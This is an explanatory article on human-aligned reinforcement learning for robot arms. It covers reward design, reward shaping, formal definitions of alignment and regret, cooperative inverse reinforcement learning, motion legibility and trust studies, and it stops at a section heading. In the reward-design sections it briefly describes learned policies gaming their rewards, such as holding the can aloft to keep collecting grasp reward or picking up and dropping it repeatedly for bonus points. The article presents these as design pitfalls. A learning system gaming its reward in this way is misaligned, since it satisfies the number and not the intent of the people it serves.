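# Human-aligned reinforcement learning in interactive robotics: what it means for a robot's policy to match human intent, and how that is tested

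## The problem: a robot that completes the task but not as the person wanted

Human-aligned reinforcement learning is a branch of robot learning that aims to make robots do their tasks the way the people around them want. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates how things are going, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. An engineer usually writes the formula for that number. Researchers who call the result human-aligned generally mean that part of the number came from people, and that the robot's behaviour now fits what those people wanted. Showing that the behaviour fits is harder than showing that part of the number came from people.

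In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) have a simulated robot arm, a Kinova Gen2, pick up a red can and set it down at a marked spot across the table. A lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread stand in the workspace as obstacles. The shortest route that hits nothing takes the can very near them. The person watching would like the arm to keep its distance, even if the trip takes longer, but nobody has said so. Kim and colleagues assume this preference. They write that people typically like a margin around obstacles, which is plausible, but they cite no measurement of how wide a margin people want or how many people want one.

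Both routes end with the can on its spot. A success check (the rule for deciding whether a run completed the task) will pass both if it tests only the can's final position. The routes differ in clearance, the smallest distance during the run between an obstacle and the robot or what it carries.

### Policy, reward and return

The arm's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next movement from what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes in numbers, such as the joint angles and the positions of the can and the obstacles, and outputs an action, such as a small displacement of the gripper. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to the time limit. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, with one action per step. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy from start to end. After each action the learner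 receives a single number called the reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the subject, puts the goal of reinforcement learning as the choice of a policy that maximises expected return. With the usual discounting of later rewards, the objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

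Here π is a policy, and π* is the best policy, the one "arg max" selects because it makes the whole average largest. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and τ∼π means that the run came from acting according to π. 𝔼 is the average over such runs, which differ because the objects may start in different places and the policy may choose actions at random. The reward at step t is r_t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead is multiplied by less than 0.01. In an episode of fixed length, the sum stops at the last step, and with γ = 1 it is the undiscounted return.

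Nothing in the formula refers to a person. Whatever the watcher wants can influence training only through r_t.

Training starts from a policy whose movements are close to random. The algorithm runs episodes, stores what happened, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to a higher return become more likely. It then repeats this with the adjusted policy. Almost every algorithm also estimates value, the return to expect from a given state onward. A state's value is the reward expected there plus the discounted value of the next state. A reward at the end of a good run therefore raises the estimate for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on back to when the gripper first closed on the can.

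### Sparse, dense and learned rewards

A sparse reward is a formula, written by an engineer, that gives the learner a reward or penalty only at a few events. Kim and colleagues' version gives a reward when the can reaches its spot and a penalty when the gripper hits an obstacle.

A dense reward is also an engineer's formula, but it scores progress at every step as well as completion. Kim and colleagues built their tasks on robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks that includes putting one can into a bin. That task's dense reward gives up to 0.1 for bringing the gripper near the can, 0.35 for grasping it, up to 0.5 for lifting it, up to 0.7 for carrying it towards the bin, and 1.0 once the can is in. Kim and colleagues add to their sparse reward a score for how closely the arm follows a predefined path.

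A learned reward is one that a program estimates from human feedback, such as comparisons between runs, demonstrations, corrections or, in Kim and colleagues' case, brain signals that follow when a person notices an error. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the person in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, instead of a designer fixing it in advance. They ask what formula would suit a robot that helps people around the house, and it is hard to think of one.

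The reward in robosuite's can task can favour the wrong route. No term in it measures the can's distance from objects it passes, and according to robosuite's documentation, an episode continues for a fixed number of steps even after success. Under the sparse reward, a robot that delivers the can at step 400 of 1,000 therefore receives 1.0 on each of about 600 remaining steps, while one that delivers it at step 440 receives about 560 in total. The stock task has no obstacles, but if somebody put a bottle in the way without changing the reward, a forty-step detour (two seconds at robosuite's default of twenty actions a second) would lower the total reward by forty, and the robot would receive nothing for avoiding the bottle.

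### Why a sparse reward gives the learner little to go on

At the start of training the arm moves more or less at random. It earns the sparse reward only if it happens to find the can, close the gripper on it, lift it, carry it to the right place and let go. *RoboBallet* (2025), which deals with planning for several robot arms at once, likewise notes that random exploration is unlikely to find the reward early in training. Until one run succeeds, there is no reward for the value estimates to carry back to earlier steps, and a run that almost delivered the can earns no more than one in which the arm never went near it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) explains that when the reward is −1 on every step until the goal is reached, a failed episode scores −1 throughout, so the learner gets almost no information on how to change its actions.

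In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), ordinary algorithms failed to learn pushing, sliding and pick-and-place from a success signal alone. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) tested several methods on six tasks where success is very rare. Its own method optimises a graded score of how well a run satisfies a formal description of the task. On a task called Unlock, this method succeeded 87.67% of the time, while two standard algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization and Soft Actor-Critic, never succeeded. The standard algorithms performed comparably only on two tasks that amount to reaching a goal in time, for which a dense reward is easy to write.

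Engineers have ways round this that involve no human feedback. *Hindsight Experience Replay* relabels failures. The program takes a run that ended in the wrong place and recomputes the rewards as if that place had been the goal, so that the learner has some successes to learn from. The arm learned all three tasks this way. *RoboBallet* reports that relabelling worked about as well as a well-tuned dense reward. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses another remedy, which adds to the sparse reward the discounted gain in some measure of progress from one step to the next. A known theorem guarantees that a policy that is best under the enlarged reward is also best under the original.

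For the can, that guarantee is also a drawback. If the original reward left out clearance, the enlarged one will train the arm faster towards a policy that still passes close to the bottle. Relabelling does not help either, because success does not depend on clearance. The sparse reward is hard to learn from, and it also omits something the person cares about. These are separate faults, and a method can fix the first without fixing the second. Human feedback might fix either, but results that show faster learning are evidence about the first fault only.

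### What makes robotics interactive

A robot arm that packs boxes behind a fence can take the shortest route because nobody is close enough to be bothered by it. Robotics becomes interactive when a person watches the robot, corrects it, teaches it or shares its workspace while it acts. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, gives a stricter definition for robots that also learn: at least one robot interacts with at least one person; the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction; the person's actions influence the robot's behaviour; and the robot's actions influence what the person does next. A robotic wheelchair that changes how it steers in response to its user's live feedback meets all these conditions. A robot that only runs a ready-made program for detecting people's moods does not, but it would if the program were learning from people's responses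 to the robot's actions.

The condition that the robot should influence the person is easy to overlook. Suppose the watcher winces when the can goes past the bottle. On the next attempt the arm swings wider, and the watcher relaxes, or perhaps now finds the detour silly. This is a closed loop, because the person reacts to what this robot is doing now and the robot learns from the reaction. Recordings of people watching some other robot can also supply a reward, but those people will never see the wider path, so they cannot object to it.

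Baraka and colleagues distinguish four common kinds of teaching signal. In the can example, a person could demonstrate by guiding the arm along a wide path, correct the arm by pushing it away from the bottle as it moves, evaluate a run as good or bad, or rank one run above another. An evaluation takes the least effort, but "bad" doesn't show whether the problem was the bottle or the speed.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

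Researchers commonly train such policies in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, before they try anything on a real robot. One reason is that training takes a long time. Kim and colleagues trained each policy for 150 episodes, or 150,000 steps, which would take a real arm a little over two hours at twenty actions a second. They repeated the training with five random seeds for every participant and reward. With a real arm, someone would also have to stand the bottle up again after many of the early episodes. Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *robosuite*, add that researchers have limited access to robot hardware and difficulty reproducing one another's results. Baraka and colleagues see a realistic simulator as a safer intermediate step, provided it has an accurate model of the surroundings.

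*RARM* (2026) also describes training on real robots instead of in simulation, either by collecting massive amounts of data or by using human demonstrations and interventions to reduce the number of trials.

Kim and colleagues' experiment uses the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The user describes a scene in a text file (a table, an arm with its joints, a can), and the engine simulates it in small time steps, computing the forces where bodies touch. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company Roboti developed MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind acquired it and made it free in October 2021, then opened its source code in May 2022. Versions for graphics processors now run many copies of a scene in parallel. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) report training policies in minutes on a single graphics processor and then running policies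 on real robots, including a Franka arm.

robosuite is a layer on top of MuJoCo that turns physics into tasks. It supplies models of commercial arms and grippers, objects, success checks and rewards. It also supplies the controllers that convert an action such as "move the gripper two centimetres left" into torques at the joints. At each step the policy sends an action, MuJoCo computes the result, and robosuite returns a new observation and a reward. When Zhu and colleagues released version 1.0 in 2020, they tried Soft Actor-Critic on its nine standard tasks, at about two days of computing per experiment. The algorithm solved three of them, and pick-and-place was not among the three.

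Neither program simulates a person with preferences about where the can goes. robosuite lets someone steer the arm with a keyboard or a 3D mouse to collect demonstrations. But reactions to the arm's own movements have to come from a live participant, a recording, or a scripted teacher, which is a program that computes feedback in place of a person.

### The decisions behind the word "aligned"

Anyone who claims that a policy is human-aligned has to decide first what the policy should match. A robot told to "put the can over there" obeys the instruction whether it takes a short route or a longer one. If the person watching prefers the longer route, only that route matches their preference, but someone in a hurry might prefer the short one. People also use "alignment" to mean matching things other than instructions and preferences.

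Once someone has stated how they want the task done, an engineer can often write that preference into the reward, for example as a small penalty for every step on which the can is within ten centimetres of an obstacle. Human feedback is worth the effort of collecting mainly when the preference is hard to state or differs from person to person.

An arm trained on people's feedback may outperform one trained on the sparse reward simply because a signal at every step makes learning easier, whatever the signal contains. A dense reward is therefore a stronger baseline, and adding the ten-centimetre penalty makes it stronger still.

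The share of successful deliveries is the same for both routes, and a score for short paths ranks the one the watcher disliked higher. Measuring clearance would address the complaint directly, as would asking the watcher.

Finally, anyone who claims that a robot's policy matches human intent has to say which people and conditions the test represents. Baraka and colleagues find that studies vary widely. They use simulated or real robots, programs that give perfect or noisy feedback, experts or novices, and laboratories or online crowds, with no standard measures across them. If the arm in the example keeps well away from the bottle because a scripted teacher rewarded it for doing so, the experiment has shown that the arm can learn the scripted rule. To find out whether people at a real table would want that rule, the researchers would have to ask them.

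## Deciding what the policy should match: instructions, intentions, preferences or values

Suppose the person at the table says "put the can on the mark", and the arm does so but knocks over the green bottle on the way. The arm has followed the instruction but not the person's intention, which was to have the can on the mark and everything else still standing. If the arm leaves the bottle upright but passes a centimetre from it, it fulfils the intention but not the person's preference for keeping well clear of the bottle. A wider path could satisfy that preference and still carry the can over the hands of a colleague at the end of the table, which most people would object to, whatever the person giving the instruction prefers.

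A policy can match instructions, intentions, preferences or social norms. These are different targets, and researchers often don't say which one they mean. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 400 papers and found that such words are often used interchangeably. It separates six goals: an aligned system might do what a person instructs, what the person intends, what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is objectively in their interest, or what it morally ought to do as individuals or society define it. The review calls the last of these "values".

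A wince, a push on the arm or a brain response to an error is evidence of a person's "revealed" preferences. These preferences can differ from what the person would want if informed. Someone who winces because they think the bottle is glass and full might accept the short route after learning that the bottle is plastic and empty. A person's interests can differ from both kinds of preference. An impatient person may like the arm to sweep fast past their face, even though this is bad for them.

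Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal, following an argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. They argue mostly that each alternative permits something bad. It is hard to put everything one cares about into an instruction, so the system ends up pursuing a proxy. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. People prefer things that hurt them, and they adapt their preferences to what they can get. Researchers who use informed preferences have to apply a corrective filter to what they observe, and a person can have an interest in stealing. Shen and colleagues admit that choosing values leaves open which values to use and who gets to choose them.

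That choice makes sense for a general-purpose system that serves many kinds of people, but it gives an experimenter little to measure when a robot arm is carrying a can. It is more workable to match one group's preferences about the movement, and to treat norms, such as not passing a load over somebody's hands, as limits that those preferences may not override.

### Three formal versions

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a definition for goals. They describe the world as a list of facts that are currently true, and a goal as a set of facts that must be true at the end. Let G^H be the goal the person stated and G* the goal the person really has. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some sequence of actions π for which

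$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R)\supseteq G^H \quad\text{but}\quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R)\not\supseteq G^*$$

Here 𝒯 is the state that results when the robot carries out π from its initial state I^R, according to its own model D^R of what its actions do. A goal is misaligned if at least one plan achieves everything the person said but not everything the person wanted. "The can is on the mark" is therefore misaligned even if the arm happens to leave the bottle standing, because that goal doesn't rule out a plan that knocks the bottle over.

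Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute bad specifications more to people's wrong beliefs about the robot than to forgetfulness, the usual explanation. In their example, a user asks for tea, and the robot takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user then supplies a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder and climbs to the good leaves, not knowing that this robot can't climb. Even so, the plan shows that the quality of the leaves matters. They argue that asking "is that all you want?" would fail because nobody thinks of mentioning that tea needs water. Similarly, someone has no reason to mention the bottle if they assume that a robot arm moves like a careful person's.

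Their definition concerns final states, though they note that a constraint on the route can be rewritten as a fact about the end, such as "the can never came within ten centimetres of an obstacle". The definition also allows no partial success. Most people would accept somewhat less clearance to save some time, and a reward can express that trade-off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person's reward is −1 for each step and a further −3 for each step that takes the can within ten centimetres of an obstacle. The short route takes 400 steps, 60 of them that close, for a return of −400 − 180 = −580. The wide route takes 440 steps, none of them that close, for a return of −440, so this person prefers it. If the robot's reward subtracts only 0.5 for each close step, the short route's return is −430 and it ranks above the wide route. A robot's reward matches the person's in this sense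 when both rank every pair of rollouts the same way.

The remaining version looks at the policy and ignores whatever reward produced it. Regret is the return a person loses because the robot follows its own policy and not the best one:

$$\text{regret}(\pi', s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s)$$

R is the person's reward, V*_R(s) is the highest expected return that any policy could earn under R from state s, and V_R^{π'}(s) is what the robot's policy π' earns from there. If the two routes above are the only ones, a policy that takes the short route has a regret of 580 − 440 = 140. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy ε-value-aligned if its regret is at most ε from every state, and exactly aligned if ε is zero. Because the limit applies to every state, a policy that usually avoids the bottle but clips it whenever the can starts at the left edge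 of the table would fail.

Regret has the same units as the person's reward. Multiplying the whole reward by ten raises the regret from 140 to 1,400, though nothing at the table has changed. In the example, one unit is one step of delay. At twenty actions a second, a regret of 140 is therefore as bad to this person as waiting an extra seven seconds. An experimenter who sets a threshold for regret should be able to translate it into similar terms.

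### When only the person knows the reward

Computing regret requires knowing the person's reward function, and people usually can't write theirs down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward at every step, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Its aim is to maximise the human's reward. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should infer that the person wants coffee, without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself.

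The human gains by teaching the robot because the two share a reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as the best the person could do would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so giving up 0.02 at first adds about 4 to the total.

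People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently than they would alone. Someone guiding the arm past the bottle by hand may exaggerate the detour to show that the robot should avoid the bottle, and a robot that copied the path would learn a wider margin than the person wants. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret than demonstrations that simply maximised reward.

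Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, developed a version in which the human makes noisy choices intended to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them as teaching. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot didn't treat the human's actions as teaching. With a much more erratic simulated human, the figures were 29% and 24%. The tests involved no real people. Fisac and colleagues also point out that more than one convention can work. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for the red object, as long as the robot interprets it that way. But a person and a robot using different conventions will misunderstand each other.

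Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning specifies what the robot should be trying to do, but, as Brown and colleagues note, it doesn't provide a way to check whether a given robot has achieved it.

### The driver's test, and what good behaviour leaves open

Brown and colleagues propose such a check, which they compare to a driving test. Any robot can take it, but only an aligned one passes. It consists of a short set of questions, which may ask for the robot's reward, the values it assigns to states, its preference between two trajectories, or the action it would take in a given state.

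The can example shows how a test of preferences works. Each step still has a cost of 1, and w is the robot's extra cost for a close step. The person's own w is 3. In the scene above, the robot takes the wide route if 60w is more than 40, which means w is above 0.67. A robot with w = 1 therefore passes, although it gives closeness to the bottle only a third of the weight the person does. Suppose the table is rearranged so that avoiding the same 60 close steps adds 100 steps. The person still wants the detour, since 180 is more than 100, but the robot with w = 1 takes the short route. If the detour adds 200 steps, the person prefers the short route, and a robot that also takes it must have a w below 3.33. A robot that matches the person's choices on both the 100-step and 200-step detours therefore has a w between 1.67 and 3.33.

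Brown and colleagues generalize this. Each comparison between something the person would do and something worse gives one inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and a robot that satisfies enough of them is provably aligned in that environment. In a small grid world where the robot has to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions were sufficient.

The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward also uses. A trained neural policy can easily violate both assumptions. The experimenters know the reward they trained it on, but the policy may not have learned to maximise that reward, and if its observations don't reveal the bottle's position, it has no way to avoid the bottle. Most such policies also can't answer questions about preferences, so the tester can only watch what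 they do, and Brown and colleagues show that exact alignment can't be proved from actions alone. A policy may choose at random, so it could make the right move once and a different move the next time.

Even perfect behaviour in an environment would not identify the reward behind it, because infinitely many rewards have the same best policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so the robot may do the right thing by accident. This probably doesn't matter if the arm will only ever carry this can across this table, because the person experiences only the behaviour. It matters once somebody moves the bottle, reuses the learned reward to train another robot, or blocks the arm's usual route so that it must choose between routes nobody compared. The dissertation *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) tests alignment by checking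 whether the robot's path closely matches one that a person demonstrated. A close match is reasonable evidence of alignment in places where someone gave a demonstration, but weaker evidence elsewhere.

Brown and colleagues also tried a version for people who can't state their reward, in a driving simulator. A person repeatedly chooses which of two trajectories they prefer, and the program condenses the answers into a test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. That is too low for a reliable test, but it was a pilot, and people's answers are noisier than a program's.

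### What the robot plans, what it does and what people see

For robots that produce a plan in words before they move, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misaligned reasoning, misaligned action and disagreement between the two. A robot's reasoning is misaligned if it plans to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance, even before it acts. Its action is misaligned if it properly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips in its grip. In the third case, the plan and the movement contradict each other, or the robot does the right thing for the wrong reasons, which makes later failures harder to anticipate.

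A policy that maps joint angles and object positions directly to gripper movements doesn't output a plan, so only its actions can be misaligned. When a robot also states a plan, such as "I will keep clear of the bottle", evaluators have to judge both the plan and the path the robot takes.

Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can feel unsafe without ever causing harm, and they connect this with two properties of motion that human-robot interaction researchers have studied for over a decade. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early on. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Anca Dragan and colleagues first drew the distinction and modelled the observer as revising the probability of each goal as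 the movement unfolds.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard formulas. The most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost, for example the shortest. Legibility is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal g*:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{[0\to t]})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

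The path up to time t is ξ_{[0→t]}, the movement lasts until T, and f(t) is a weight that is usually larger for early moments. Suppose two marks are side by side and the can goes straight towards the left one, so that the watcher gives the left mark a 50% probability until halfway and is certain of it afterwards. With equal weights, the legibility is 0.75. If the arm first curves out to the left and the watcher is certain after a quarter of the time, the legibility rises to 0.875. The curved path is longer, so it is less predictable to someone who already knew the goal.

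Both properties differ from clearance. An arm taking a wide path round the bottle may look, for the first second, as if it is heading for the wrong mark. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety, so a watcher who complains about the arm may be reacting to not knowing where it is going. In that case, an experimenter who trains the arm only to keep its distance from the bottle would not address the complaint.

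### Does matching a partner's reward help the partner?

Most researchers so far have assumed that people benefit when a robot adopts their reward. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this assumption with 54 students at the University of Michigan. In a simulation resembling a video game, each participant led a soldier through 40 sites in search of gunmen. At every site a program recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which reduced health by five points if a gunman was there. The participant made the final choice and then rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider.

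Each participant played three missions, each with a different recommender. One recommender assumed that the participant weighed health against time the same way it did. Another estimated the participant's weights from their choices and used them to predict behaviour, but still optimised for its own weights. The adaptive recommender estimated the participant's weights and optimised for them. For 30 participants, the estimate started from a prior (an initial guess) that the researchers had computed from earlier players. For the other 24, it started from a flat prior, which treated all weights as equally likely.

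| Average score | Informed prior, no learning | Informed prior, adaptive | Flat prior, no learning | Flat prior, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

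With the flat prior, adaptation raised trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the recommender, and reduced workload. The recommender that learned but did not adapt did little better than the one that learned nothing. With the informed prior, adaptation made no significant difference except that people were less willing to rely on the recommender. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although participants with the flat prior thought they were doing better with the adaptive recommender. They usually had enough information to decide well on their own.

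Some of the gain in agreement follows from the design. A program that learns from somebody's choices will recommend what that person was about to choose, and people may trust advice that agrees with them. The comparison also depends on how bad the fixed recommender was. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, found the same pattern with 12 participants. The non-adaptive recommenders in that study also took their weights from the flat prior, although people in this task tend to care more about health than time. The researchers were still collecting data, so some of the 12 may reappear among the later 24. Trust in the non-learning recommender with the informed prior was higher than trust in the adaptive one with the flat prior. Those were different groups of people, so the gap may mean little, but it is consistent with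 the idea that a good default can do much of what personal adaptation does.

The benefit may also depend on risk. In simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues varied how often a site held a threat. A simulated person trusted even a recommender with very different weights when threats were rare, but lost trust in it when they were common. Matching an extremely cautious person's weights exactly could also reduce trust. The program recommended the armoured robot based on expected losses, but the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, which was usually time wasted on an empty house. The simulated people followed a formula in which trust rises when a recommendation turns out well by their own weights, so some link between misalignment and distrust was built into the simulations. The paper also describes a study with people,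 but its figures are those of the 24 participants above, who all played at a single level of threat. None of these studies has yet shown the effect of risk with real people.

For the can, this suggests finding out what most people want before building anything that adapts to each person. It also suggests that a preference about clearance will matter more if the can holds hot soup. But trust is not the same as low regret, and it is a large step to apply findings about on-screen recommendations to an arm moving next to somebody.

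### Unstable, mistaken and conflicting preferences

One may object that a person's preferences are a poor target. The person watching may want the robot to keep well clear on Monday and find that tiresome by Friday, may be wrong about the bottle, or may want a path that puts the colleague at risk.

Mistakes about facts are the easiest to deal with. The experimenter can tell the watcher that the bottle is empty plastic and ask again. This moves the target from revealed to informed preferences, but it has a drawback that Shen and colleagues name, which is that researchers now decide which corrections to make. Telling somebody what the bottle is made of seems harmless, but overruling their dislike of a near miss because the arm has never hit anything is more doubtful, since the dislike may be what they want the robot to respect.

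Human preferences are harder to match when they change over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's reward stays fixed, and a robot that keeps learning can drop that assumption. But people also change because of the robot. Someone who has watched a hundred deliveries without incident may stop minding the short route, and a robot that updates its policy every time the person winces may never become familiar enough for that to happen. Shen and colleagues want researchers to treat alignment as a process in which people and systems adapt to each other. I think this description is right, but it gives experimenters no single moment at which to test alignment. The practical course is to date any claim of alignment and test it again later.

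Conflict with a bystander has no such remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a game with several people who have competing aims, but leave it to later work. Shen and colleagues favour combining individual views fairly, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. At a table with two people, it is simpler to give the colleague a veto over anything that passes near their hands and let the watcher's preference decide the rest. This also keeps safety separate from preference. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, counts alignment as evidence of safety only where researchers tie it to reduced hazards.

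### What to write down before training

An experimenter can settle most of these choices on one page before the first episode, and should, because afterwards it is tempting to define the target as whatever the policy turned out to do. For the can, the page might contain the following:

- The target is the preference of adults who watch the arm from across the table, after someone has told them what the objects are. It is not the instruction, which both routes satisfy.
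- They want the can to stay at least ten centimetres from every obstacle and will accept up to three extra seconds for it. Both figures come from asking a stated number of people, or else the page says that the experimenters guessed them.
- The can never passes over anyone's hands, whatever the watchers prefer.
- The claim covers these five objects in any arrangement on this table, including arrangements where the detour is too long to be worth it.
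- The claim is about the policy's behaviour. If the experimenters also want to say that the learned reward matches the watchers' preferences, they will test it on pairs of rollouts that played no part in training.
- If more than a third of a new group of watchers prefer the short route when they see both, the experimenters will drop the word "aligned".

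## Writing the reward or learning it from people

Once experimenters have chosen a target, they need a numerical reward that represents it for the learner. An engineer can write the reward as a formula, or a program can estimate it from people's choices, movements, words or reactions.

### Terms, weights and tuning

A dense reward for pick-and-place usually has a term for each stage of the task and a penalty for collisions. For the can, an engineer might write

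$$r_t = w_1\,(1-\tanh(10\,d_t)) + w_2\,g_t + w_3\,h_t + w_4\,p_t - w_5\,c_t$$

d_t is the distance in metres between the gripper and the can. The tanh function compresses this distance, so the reaching term is about 0.04 at 20 centimetres, 0.54 at 5 centimetres and 1 at contact. g_t is 1 while the gripper holds the can, and h_t rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper lifts the can to carrying height. p_t is 1 when the can stands on the mark, and c_t is 1 when the arm or the can touches an obstacle. The weights w_1 to w_5 set how much each term counts.

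The weights constrain one another. Once the can is on the mark and the gripper has let go, the grasping and lifting terms fall to zero, so unless w_4 is larger than w_2 + w_3, the arm gets the most reward by holding the can in the air until the episode ends. Engineers mostly find out how much larger w_4 should be, and how heavy to make the collision penalty, by training a policy, watching how it behaves, changing the weights and training again.

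Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020), in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, describe a small project of this kind, in which a simulated Fetch arm had to move a block to a goal. The program relabelled failed runs throughout. Under the sparse reward, training converged after about 650 epochs (rounds of training). Penalties for the gripper's distance from the goal along the three axes, weighted 10, 5 and 1, cut this to about 400, and they worked best when multiplied by ten. Another reward was meant to make the arm travel along one axis at a time, but the researchers had to divide its penalties by ten because the arm stopped moving vertically under the larger ones. They give one convergence figure per reward and no spread across random seeds, so the speeds are rough.

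Training with the taxi reward took about 700 epochs, longer than with the sparse reward, but the arm learned the taxi path. A reward formula can therefore impose a style of movement as well as a goal.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a bonus for progress to a sparse reward, as in *Beyond Pixels*, is called reward shaping. The kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged has the form

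$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ is any score the engineer assigns to states, s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The potential of the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. If the engineer also sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the sum is simply −Φ(s_0). Shaping then shifts every policy's return from that start by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Nagpal and colleagues credit this guarantee to Ng.

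Suppose the potential is 1 while the gripper holds the can and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The robot then gains 1 point for picking up the can and loses 1 for dropping it. With an ordinary bonus of 1 point per grasp, dropping the can has no penalty, so the robot could pick it up and drop it fifty times for 50 points. If delivering the can earns less than that, the best policy never delivers it.

A potential that is low near the bottle would not keep the arm away from it. The arm would lose points as the can approached the bottle and regain them as the can moved away, so the close route would carry no net penalty. A preference for clearance has to go into the reward itself, as a penalty that moving away does not cancel.

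### What tuning for success leaves out

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe reward design in practice as informal trial and error that ends when the robot's behaviour looks acceptable. The result depends on what the engineer checks. If the engineer checks the success rate, tuning ends once the can reliably reaches its mark. By then the arm may have learned from a heavy collision penalty never to touch the bottle, but the formula above gives the same reward for a gap of one centimetre as for a gap of twelve.

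Nagpal and colleagues noticed, for example, that their robot arm tended to press down on the table when the block or the goal lay on its surface. The original reward did not penalize this. They added a heavier penalty on vertical distance because they had watched the arm move, and they would not have known to do so from the success rate alone.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on a real robot. Policies trained on success labels learned to put plates and cutlery in the right places on a table, but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. Engineers can add a reward term for each such fault, but each term adds another weight to tune. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that shaping a reward often makes it more open to spurious correlations, where the robot is rewarded for something that usually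 accompanies success but has no value in itself.

### Comparing two runs

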